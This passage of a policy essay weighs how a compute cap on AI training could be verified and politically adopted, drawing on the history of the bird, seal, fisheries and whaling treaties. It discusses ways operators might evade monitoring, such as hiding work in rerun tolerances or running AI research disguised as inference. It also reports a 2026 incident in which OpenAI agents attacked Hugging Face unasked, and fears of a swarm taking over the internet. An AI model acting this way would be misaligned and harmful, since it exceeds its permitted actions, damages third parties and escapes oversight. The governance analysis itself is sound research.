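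Power readings alone could not enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP at a site of this size. They would be much more useful for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because the durations in the table would be a thousand times longer, or nearly three years in the worst case.

### Rerunning samples of declared work

Verifiers could choose some of the declared tasks at random, repeat them and compare the answers. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that a sample of k records includes at least one false record is

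1 − (1 − f)^k.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1 percent of records were falsely reported, 3,200 checks would expose this with 96 percent probability. The number of checks is the same whether the data centre has a million records or a trillion. Bird wardens could not sample kills this way, because there was no list of every hunter's kills.

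Rerunning work exactly is difficult because chips round their results, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then rounds 100.8 up to 101.

*Hawkeye* (2026) warns that even an honest rerun of training may not match the original exactly. If verifiers accept approximate matches, an operator can hide some things within the differences they allow.

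Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that much of this variation is predictable. A program on an ordinary processor exactly reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip when given the chip type, the software and the number of requests processed together. Operators would have to record only one extra number for each pass through the model. The method fails for a few programs in which the order of addition is unpredictable, and Cankaya tested inference rather than training. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that verifiers will still need statistical comparisons wherever hardware and software vary.

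Rival governments would also need somewhere to rerun the computations. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre both sides trust with their secrets "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping confidential data inside the monitored facility and building the checking system from parts already on sale.

### Network records and proofs of training

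Random checks work only if the operator can't rewrite the records afterwards. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the data that passed. An auditor could later ask for the original data and check that it matched the hash. The device would make it hard to get a finished model out unnoticed, though it would not stop a hidden training run.

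The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says such devices must intercept nearly all communication to be effective. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version, the hardware company Amodo Design listed 17 engineering tasks for this approach and rated only four as active.

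A simpler measure is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this can mean sending hundreds of gigabytes at a time, while a written answer takes a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow ones outside, which they think would need only minor changes to existing technology. But a single group of 128 H100s could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit.

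Developers could also save copies of a model during training so that verifiers could repeat the training steps between those copies. Baker and colleagues list detecting faked code and data as an unsolved problem for such checks. Cryptographic proofs can confirm a calculation without revealing its contents, but proofs for large models need a lot of memory. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found no published design for a network card that fingerprints a model's internal data as it travels between chips. A proof that one model was trained honestly also does not show that the operator trained no others.

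### Records kept by the chips

Some AI chips can already prove which software they are running and isolate a program from the machine's operator. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes these features as a patchwork and proposes extending them to whole data centres. Baker and colleagues think chips could give verifiers the most detailed view of how the chips are used, but a government would have to trust a chip that its rival may have designed or tampered with. Owners might also have to replace less secure chips.

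Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips to save snapshots of their memory or control which other chips they connect to. In 2024 they estimated that designing and testing one version would take less than two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports wide disagreement among experts about such hardware. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

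### What a FLOP limit measures

A bag limit directly restricts the harm, which is the killing of ducks, while a compute cap restricts FLOP, which are only a proxy for what a model can do. MIRI defends the proxy by arguing that training compute tracks capability fairly well, especially if governments also restrict research, and that it tracks cost. But the known relationship between compute and performance holds only if algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

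MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues from 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster fall. At a threefold rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one that takes

10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

today. The table extends the calculation, with a tenfold rate to illustrate faster progress.

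| Years from now | Today's equivalent of 10^24 FLOP, threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 10^29 |

A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need large experiments to find and test improvements, but nobody knows how much slower it would be. Progress would also erode some of the cap's effect before the cap began, since MIRI expected its treaty to take one or two years to come into force.

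### Reinforcement learning and inference

The effect of a FLOP limit also depends on which operations the rules count. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a program adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, though its purpose is training. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training after writing half a trillion tokens of practice attempts. If the rules did not count the FLOP used to generate those attempts, the limit would allow far more training.

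Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. As they spend more on reinforcement learning and inference, a cap on the initial training run covers less of what makes a model capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. That would also weaken power monitoring, which relies on training and inference having different patterns of power use.

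Spreading training over many sites does not change its total FLOP, but verifiers would have to establish which runs contributed to the same model, as they would if a run were split among rental companies.

### Lowering the cap and restricting research

Regulators could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but each reduction would make hidden clusters more dangerous because they could exceed the cap sooner. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, regulators would have to cut the cap from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years to offset the gains. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could then exceed the cap in less than eight weeks instead of four years.

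Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. MIRI acknowledges that this restriction would be harder to verify if AI systems able to do AI research were widely available. Inspectors can interview a few thousand human researchers, but copies of an AI model could do similar work on chips that appeared to be running ordinary inference.

### Limiting the share of compute spent on progress

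*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes towards making AI more capable. The company would log all its work in chip-hours, classify it and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, research and training that improve capabilities take 66 percent of compute without a limit and 20 percent with one. Reinforcement learning and experiments on new algorithms would count towards the limit, so it would cover much that a FLOP cap misses.

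Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company with a 20 percent limit might be using 26 percent. Its research would go somewhat faster than allowed, much as a little poaching slightly increases the number of ducks killed. A method with that error would be useless for enforcing a low FLOP cap, because 6 percent of the chips at Colossus 2 could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six hours.

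The limit would have to tighten as companies bought more chips. If a company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, then after about 16 months 20 percent of it would be more than 66 percent of the original total. Work is also hard to classify, because safety work can make models more capable too. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, but admit they have no crisp definition.

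*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety work whose code and results they publish. Auditors would not have to decide what counted as safety work, because a company would gain little from research its rivals could read. The proposals are tentative and came from less than a week's work.

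### Limiting how well a model predicts text

Governments could instead limit a measured property of the model itself. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one half would reduce the perplexity to 2, and a lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms and data that helped a model predict text. Developers can also measure it during training and stop before they reach a limit.

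But perplexity would probably miss much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity might push developers to use more reinforcement learning. Developers might also be able to manipulate the score. MIRI also argues that cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity, means little until somebody connects it to what a model can do.

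### Whether evaluations could replace bird counts

Lifland and colleagues would adjust their limits using regular tests of what AI models can do. This resembles adaptive harvest management, in which officials use each bird survey to set later hunting seasons and to judge rival models of the bird population. Part of that method could transfer to AI. Suppose one forecast is that the best model allowed under a cap will solve 40 percent of a secret set of problems next year, another is that it will solve 55 percent, and such forecasts are typically off by 8 points. If the model solves 52 percent, regulators who had trusted both forecasts equally would now consider the second about 2.9 times as credible as the first. They would give it a weight of 74 percent and could lower the cap.

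Tests of what models can do would have to be much better than they are now. MIRI notes that results may not carry over to the real world and that testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. Scher and Thiergart point out that a government testing a rival's model would also have to confirm that it had the right one. Biologists use ground counts to correct for the ducks that aircrews miss, but no similar check can establish a model's full abilities.

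A bird survey also measures the population the treaty protects, whereas a capability test measures something that might lead to harm, and nobody knows which score marks the point of danger. If officials allow too much hunting, the next survey can show the decline while enough ducks remain to recover. A test of a finished model might reveal a dangerous ability only after the model exists, when MIRI fears it could be impossible to contain. Testing at intervals during training would reduce that risk if the abilities appeared gradually enough for someone to notice.

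## Who accepted limits: political support in the 1910s and in 2026

Even accurate chip counts are useful only if governments want a limit. In the 1910s, most supporters of the bird treaty stood to gain from it, and the market hunters who stood to lose had little influence. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for slower development, but none of their proposals included a cap on training compute. The American and Chinese governments both dismissed the most prominent of these requests within two days.

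### Who wanted the bird treaty

Sport hunters were early and influential supporters. Schmidt's *The Migratory Bird Treaty Centennial* traces their campaign to the magazine *Forest and Stream*, which opposed spring shooting and in 1894 called for a ban on selling game. Its editor, George Bird Grinnell, and Theodore Roosevelt, both keen hunters, campaigned together against market hunters and "game hogs". Sport hunters stood to gain from limits, because every duck killed for sale was one they could no longer shoot. A ban on sales hardly restricted them, and although a shorter season meant less shooting time, they could expect more ducks each autumn in return. Schmidt was writing for Ducks Unlimited, whose members are mostly hunters, and may give hunters too much credit.

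The Audubon societies took up bird protection in response to the trade in feathers for hats, and women's clubs and scientists joined them. Recent losses of wildlife helped them persuade the public. In NHPR's *Something Wild*, the historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey says Americans had thought the passenger pigeon and the bison inexhaustible, and were shocked when the pigeon disappeared and the bison population collapsed. He also says political leaders of the period were unusually willing to listen to scientists.

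From 1911, Winchester and other gun and ammunition makers financed the American Game Protective and Propagation Association, which lobbied for the Weeks-McLean Act and then for the treaty. These companies also sold cartridges to market hunters, but they would have sold far fewer cartridges overall if there were no ducks left to hunt.

Farmers had a different reason to support the treaty. Its supporters claimed that insect-eating birds prevented about $1 billion in crop losses a year. Nobody could have measured this accurately, but the argument gave people who never hunted a reason to care about warblers. Supporters kept using it after America entered the First World War, which delayed the 1918 Act. The national association of game commissioners resolved unanimously that protecting these birds was an important war measure. Holmes later used the same argument in *Missouri v. Holland*, warning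 of a future in which "the protectors of our forests and our crops are destroyed".

Support also crossed party lines. Two Republicans sponsored the 1913 act, and President William Howard Taft, also a Republican, signed it. His Democratic successor, Woodrow Wilson, concluded the treaty and signed the 1918 act. The car manufacturer Henry Ford publicly backed the treaty.

### Who lost, and what the negotiators conceded

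Market hunters and game dealers lost their legal business. They were scattered across the marshes and had no organization to match the Audubon societies or the Boone and Crockett Club, Roosevelt and Grinnell's association of wealthy hunters. The hotels and railways that profited from the trade had more influence, but wild ducks were a small part of their income.

Spring shooters lost a season they had enjoyed for generations, and some fought back. Frank McAllister, the Missouri attorney general whose arrest preceded *Missouri v. Holland*, had been shooting waterfowl on a spring day in 1919. According to Schmidt, he believed only Missouri could regulate hunting there and wanted to test the law. Most states had opposed federal control of the birds unless there was a treaty.

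The Indigenous hunters of northern Canada and Alaska, whose spring hunt became illegal, probably lost the most relative to what they had. Neither government consulted them, which made the treaty easier to conclude, but nobody could enforce the spring hunting ban in the North.

The negotiators made concessions to groups that did have a voice. Schmidt credits two scientists, Gordon Hewitt of Canada and Edward Nelson of the United States, with settling the disagreements over hunting seasons. Their compromise allowed a season of up to three and a half months, and sport hunters gave up spring hunting but kept autumn hunting. Shorebird hunters on the northern Atlantic coast got an earlier opening date, and British Columbia kept control of its seasons for cranes, swans and curlew despite the ten-year closure elsewhere. This exception weakened protection for a few kinds of bird in one province, but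 the rest of the treaty could still work.

A similar exception would weaken a compute cap more than it weakened the treaty. Developers could move their largest training runs to a country that set its own ceiling, whereas a curlew hunter in Ontario gained little from looser rules in British Columbia.

### Friendly neighbours and low stakes

The two governments had been at peace for a century, and neither saw the other's migratory birds as a threat. If Canada had enforced the treaty badly, Americans would have had fewer birds to hunt. Great Britain also depended on American supplies for the war it was fighting, so it had no reason to quarrel with Washington over game laws. Schmidt found little opposition in Canada, where Parliament quickly passed an act to implement the treaty.

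Even so, the process was slow. Conservationists lobbied for nearly a decade to get the 1913 act. The governments began drafting a treaty in 1914, stopped for about a year because of the war, and resumed in February 1916. After the signing, it took almost four more years for Congress to implement the treaty and the Supreme Court to uphold it. Most of the difficulty was domestic, because the American government had to overcome opposition from its own states. The remaining disagreements with Canada were about hunting dates and species.

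Friendly relations and low stakes made the diplomacy easy, but for governments to act at all, the treaty also needed organized supporters who expected to benefit and opponents who were easy to defeat. A compute treaty between the United States and China would have neither friendly relations nor low stakes. It might still find domestic support, because some of the companies it would restrict have begun to ask for restraint.

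### The July letter and the September essay

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the world had no way to coordinate a slowdown. The letter had 1,134 signers that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

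The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. News coverage missed this distinction. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described them as urging the government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Some signers did want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

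*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone asking them to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

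His first step was for each leading company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. They would need government help because some of this coordination could be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

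Amodei ranked the possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before companies released new models. A still harder one would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI). He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. His proposal is less like a compute cap than the comparison suggests, because missile treaties set a number that inspectors can check, while he set no number of FLOP and wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

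He also said he had seen little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. Bird officials could decide how long to close a season based on how fast a species breeds, but nobody has a comparable basis for estimating how much time safety research needs.

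### How companies and governments responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei that development should slow. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that companies needed the government's help with international coordination. He also promised to admit outside evaluators and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. ABC News also counts Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, among the leaders who wanted a slowdown. Google DeepMind's strategy chief had signed the July letter, and a Google scientist, Stephanie Chan, wrote in a comment on it that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was one of several AI leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

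Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, considers the risks overblown. President Trump phoned him on September 14 during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speaker. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump told the audience "the robots will not be taking over". Nvidia is in some ways like the gun makers of 1911, since both sell the equipment that a limit would restrict. But gun makers had a reason to support limits, because their future sales depended on there being ducks to shoot. Nvidia has no such reason to support a compute cap, which would directly reduce the number of chips its customers need.

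In posts that day, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and described a conspiracy against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Sport hunters and gun makers are a partial answer, because they sought limits on hunting so that there would be something left to hunt. Trump's suspicion still has some basis, because an industry leader can also gain from rules that hold back its competitors.

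Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded the same day, calling the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described the proposed slowdown as a way to contain China, and that European governments ruled out halting AI.

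Trump thought a slowdown would help China, and Chinese state media thought it would help the United States. They made different assumptions about whether China would comply. If only American companies slowed down, China could catch up. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead for longer. Amodei made the Chinese fear more plausible by combining his proposed slowdown with a call to keep advanced chips from China. When the bird treaty was signed in 1916, neither government had to wonder whether the other wanted a close season to get ahead.

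### The incident channel and the White House accord

Trump and Xi met in Washington ten days later. Their agreement on AI incidents and a dialogue fell well short of what Amodei and Altman had asked for, although *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the new channel to a nuclear hotline. In the statements it quotes, both governments agree to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to establish the channel, but neither mentions slowing development. The channel could still help a later treaty, since a government that detects a suspicious training run needs someone to call. Paul Triolo, an adviser at the consultancy DGA, told Forlini before the summit that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. He thought any agreement was a long way off because the two countries had yet to agree on basic points such as which models to test.

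On September 29, two weeks after calling the risks a hoax, Trump published a safety accord with the industry. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signers as Huang, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The accord recommends that companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities, put a dedicated team in charge of safety controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The six companies already followed several of these practices.

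The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. The accord would restrict computing little, as Huang's signature indicates. A company could follow all four recommendations and still double its purchases of Nvidia's chips every year.

### The November proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei outlined a possible American law that would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day version of this wait immediately.

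Amodei wanted the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. In 1913 conservationists needed federal power because the states were doing too little, but in 2026 several states had passed frontier AI laws before Congress had. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that Congress should not stop states from going further, and that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

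OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz. ABC News reported that Altman had written in September that competition should not let AI's capabilities "get ahead of alignment and monitoring". That principle ties progress to safeguards but does not limit compute.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they proposed or agreed | Ceiling on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | AI company employees | International work on tools for slowing AI | None |
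| September 12 | Amodei | Outside evaluators, then limits on the rate of progress | None |
| September 25–26 | United States and China | An incident channel and a dialogue | None |
| September 29 | Six technology executives | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| November 30 | Amodei | Mandatory testing and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days | None |
| November 30 | Anthropic | A 14-day waiting period, as an experiment | None |

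Support for these proposals is therefore weak evidence of support for a compute cap. Under Amodei's waiting period, a company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and sell access to it immediately, but could not use it for AI research until the period ended. The draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid that training run no matter how careful the company was. The companies have mostly endorsed measures that let them keep training and selling larger models, much as sport hunters endorsed a treaty that preserved the autumn season.

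### Critics who think limits would help China or fail

Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was "self-serving editorializing" from a company trying to preserve a shrinking lead. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". A self-serving argument can still be correct, as the sport hunters' case against market hunting was. But these suspicions matter politically, because a government that thinks a limit is a trick will not agree to it.

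A stronger objection is that if the American lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, American companies could lose much of it by observing long waiting periods while Chinese companies observed none. Mowshowitz and Amodei reply that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. Both support bills to tighten controls on chips. Those controls might protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they would also give China more reason to see the slowdown as containment, which could make a treaty harder to reach.

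Amodei shares part of the objection. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also accepts that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors enforcing a rule on how companies use a finished model would face a different problem from those enforcing a cap on training, because they would have to know which model a company was using for the research. Evaluators inside an American company might find that out. Americans could be as confident about Chinese companies only if China admitted similar evaluators to them.

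### Critics who think the steps too weak

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time Amodei's proposals would gain. The results, reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
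|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are based on the generous assumption that companies apply the waiting period to every improvement in their models. Lifland also estimates that delaying one training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

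He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Within the United States, he prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research, an idea close to the one Dean and Larsen developed. One of his two models for the international agreement is the draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A true compute cap was therefore part of the debate in late 2026, but its advocates were outside researchers rather than the companies or governments that would have to accept it.

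The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would bring AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waiting periods would then gain 84 days. His estimate is higher than Lifland's because he assumes, in Amodei's favour, that all progress stops during each period, though in practice researchers could keep working with the previous model. Häggström regards even 84 days as hopelessly inadequate and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

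Amodei argues that Anthropic should continue because it can influence other companies more if it is among the leaders. Mowshowitz doubts that this influence justifies continuing, because a leading company also pushes its rivals to go faster. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and others could take its customers and continue, so the direct delay might be small. Häggström hopes that stopping would also alert the public and governments to the danger.

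Federal rules under the 1913 act restricted spring shooting in the United States before any treaty bound Canada to do the same. But acting first required little sacrifice, because ducks that Americans spared in March flew to Canada to breed, and many of their young came south again in the autumn. American hunters therefore recovered part of what they had given up, even without Canadian cooperation.

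## How the bird treaty compares with other international limits

The bird treaty was between two friendly countries, and neither could gain much by cheating. Governments have also tried to limit fishing, sealing, whaling and nuclear missiles, often with less trust and more at stake. The results of those efforts help show how much the bird treaty's success depended on its easy circumstances.

### Fish, seals and birds

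The United States and Great Britain concluded three wildlife treaties between 1908 and 1916, and only the first failed. In *The Dawn of Conservation Diplomacy*, Dorsey attributes the success of the later two to conservationists who had learned to combine scientific evidence, public sentiment and economic incentives.

The Inland Fisheries Treaty of 1908 covered the waters along the border, including the Great Lakes, where eight states and Ontario each made their own rules for the same fish. A joint inquiry in 1897 found five completely different codes of law on Lake Erie alone. In their history of the fishery, Gaden, Brant and Lambe quote a Canadian member of Parliament who said in 1895 that if the Americans were determined to deplete the waters, "let us have our share". Under the treaty, a joint commission would write one set of rules for both sides. Canada's Parliament adopted the commission's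 rules as soon as it received them in 1910, but Congress never put them into force.

Dorsey blames the fishermen's loud objections and the lack of a strong lobby on the other side. Gaden, Brant and colleagues (2026) add that the treaty gave the commission too much power at the expense of the states and Ontario. A second agreement failed in 1946 for the same reason. A third succeeded in 1954 because its commission could do research, coordinate the governments and control an invasive parasite, the sea lamprey, but could not regulate fishing. By then Lake Erie's cisco fishery had collapsed. Boats that had caught cisco by the ton in 1924 found only strays in 1925.

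The bird treaty also took power from the states, so the loss of state power alone cannot explain why Congress carried out that treaty but not the fisheries treaty. The bird treaty gave the power to federal officials, whereas the fisheries treaty would have given it to a body that the United States shared with Canada. The draft compute treaty by Scher and colleagues is closer to the fisheries treaty in this respect, although the United States could veto decisions by the compute treaty's technical body.

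Fur seals were a harder problem because four countries had a stake in them. Most bred on the Pribilof Islands in Alaska but spent about three-quarters of their lives on the high seas, where anyone could shoot them. Hunters on land could pick out young males, which the herd could spare. Hunters at sea also killed females, and according to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, one shot could kill a mother, her unborn pup and the pup she was nursing on shore. The Pribilof herd fell from about 2.5 million to near 200,000.

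An early attempt to protect the Pribilof seals failed because it left out Japan. In 1893 arbitrators imposed a closed season and a buffer zone on American and Canadian sealers. Canadian crews crossed the ocean and destroyed most of the smaller Russian and Japanese herds. Japanese crews, whom the ruling did not bind, then came to the Pribilofs to hunt. A compute cap that covered only the United States and China could fail in a similar way if developers moved to a third country with enough chips.

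In the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, signed in 1911, the United States, Great Britain, Japan and Russia banned sealing at sea. In return, Canada and Japan each received 15 percent of the skins that the Americans took on land, with a guaranteed minimum of 1,000 skins each. In a year with no commercial hunt, the United States owed each of them $10,000, unless an official count had found fewer than 100,000 seals. Canada and Japan therefore had a reason to want the herd to grow.

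The treaty also made cheating difficult. Any member's officers could seize a ship caught sealing on the high seas, though only the ship's own country could try the crew. Members refused to import these sealskins without an official mark from the legal hunt, so a captain who evaded the patrols still had trouble selling his catch. The seals recovered to more than two million, and the treaty lasted until 1941.

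FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes hunting seals at sea as inefficient. Ending it left more skins for everybody, and governments could use the gain to compensate those who lost out. A compute cap would produce no similar gain to share, because its main benefit would be a lower risk of catastrophe, which governments cannot divide up and distribute as compensation.

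Dorsey's explanation fits all three treaties, but the opponents also got weaker from one treaty to the next. Fishermen worked along the whole border in 1908, while many Canadian sealers had left the business before 1911 and market hunters had no strong organization in 1916. Three cases are too few to tell whether better campaigning or weaker opposition mattered more. The companies that a compute cap would restrict are much richer and better connected than any of these groups.

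### Whaling quotas and false reports

Until the 1920s, Antarctic whalers had to bring their catch to shore stations, where colonial governments controlled them through licences. Stern ramps and equipment for making fresh water at sea then allowed companies to process whales on factory ships. Dorsey notes in *Environmental Diplomacy* that these ships could stay at sea for months and fly any flag, which made them extremely hard to regulate. Better methods of training AI models across scattered sites could weaken controls on large data centres in much the same way.

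Governments agreed on weak whaling rules in 1931 and on stricter ones in 1937, which Japan refused to follow. A 1946 treaty created the International Whaling Commission, which set yearly quotas. It counted the Antarctic catch in blue whale units, with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. The unit roughly tracked how much oil a whale yielded, so a fleet could stay within the quota while killing the rarest species. Like FLOP, the unit was easy to count but only loosely connected to the harm.

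Any member of the International Whaling Commission could exempt itself from a new rule by objecting to it, and the commission had no power to punish. American diplomats had insisted on this because they thought whaling countries would otherwise refuse to join. Dorsey writes that a conservation organization could not have both power and members.

The Soviet Union joined the international whaling convention but lied about its catch. It reported killing 185,778 whales over forty years in the Antarctic. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* puts the true number at 338,336 or more, so at least 45 percent of the catch went unreported. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets, but they mostly helped the crews meet production targets. The illegal catches continued after 1972, even with international observers on the factory ships. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*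 describes a Japanese observer who missed or ignored an illegally caught blue whale while drinking vodka.

Whaling inspectors could easily see evidence of illegal catches, since blue whales can be more than 25 metres long, but they worked for a government that wanted the whales. Data centre inspectors would need to work for someone who wanted to find breaches, which is why the draft compute treaty provides for joint American and Chinese inspections.

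Scientists got the true figures only after Soviet data became available in the 1990s. Other governments had known about some of the cheating much earlier, but American and British diplomats kept defending the commission as a symbol of cooperation. In the 1970s Congress let the president restrict the fishing rights of countries that ignored the commission's rules. Dorsey thinks this threat contributed at least slightly to the commission's 1982 decision to ban commercial whaling.

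### A bird treaty with the Soviet Union

Soviet officials negotiated a bird treaty with the United States while Soviet fleets were still catching whales illegally. The two governments signed it in Moscow in November 1976 after two years of talks. It protects more than 200 species and encourages both countries to create refuges and do joint research. In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Ornithological Detente* (1976), one of the American signers calls the Soviets "most cooperative". According to the treaty text, *Conservation of Migratory Birds and Their Environment* (1976), the governments exchanged ratifications in October 1978.

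The treaty required little of either side. *Migratory Bird Treaty with Russia* (2011) quotes its rule that governments must set hunting seasons to provide for the "preservation and maintenance of stocks". Each government could largely decide for itself what that required. Allowing too much hunting would have given neither government an advantage in the Cold War.

Dorsey argues that environmental diplomacy needs a great deal of goodwill and trust, and notes that the United States has many treaties with Canada but few with Mexico. The US–Soviet treaty suggests that rivals can manage with less trust when neither has much to lose. That is encouraging for modest steps, such as the new US–Chinese channel for AI incidents, but it is weak evidence that rivals could keep to a cap on a technology with military uses.

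### Missile inspections between nuclear rivals

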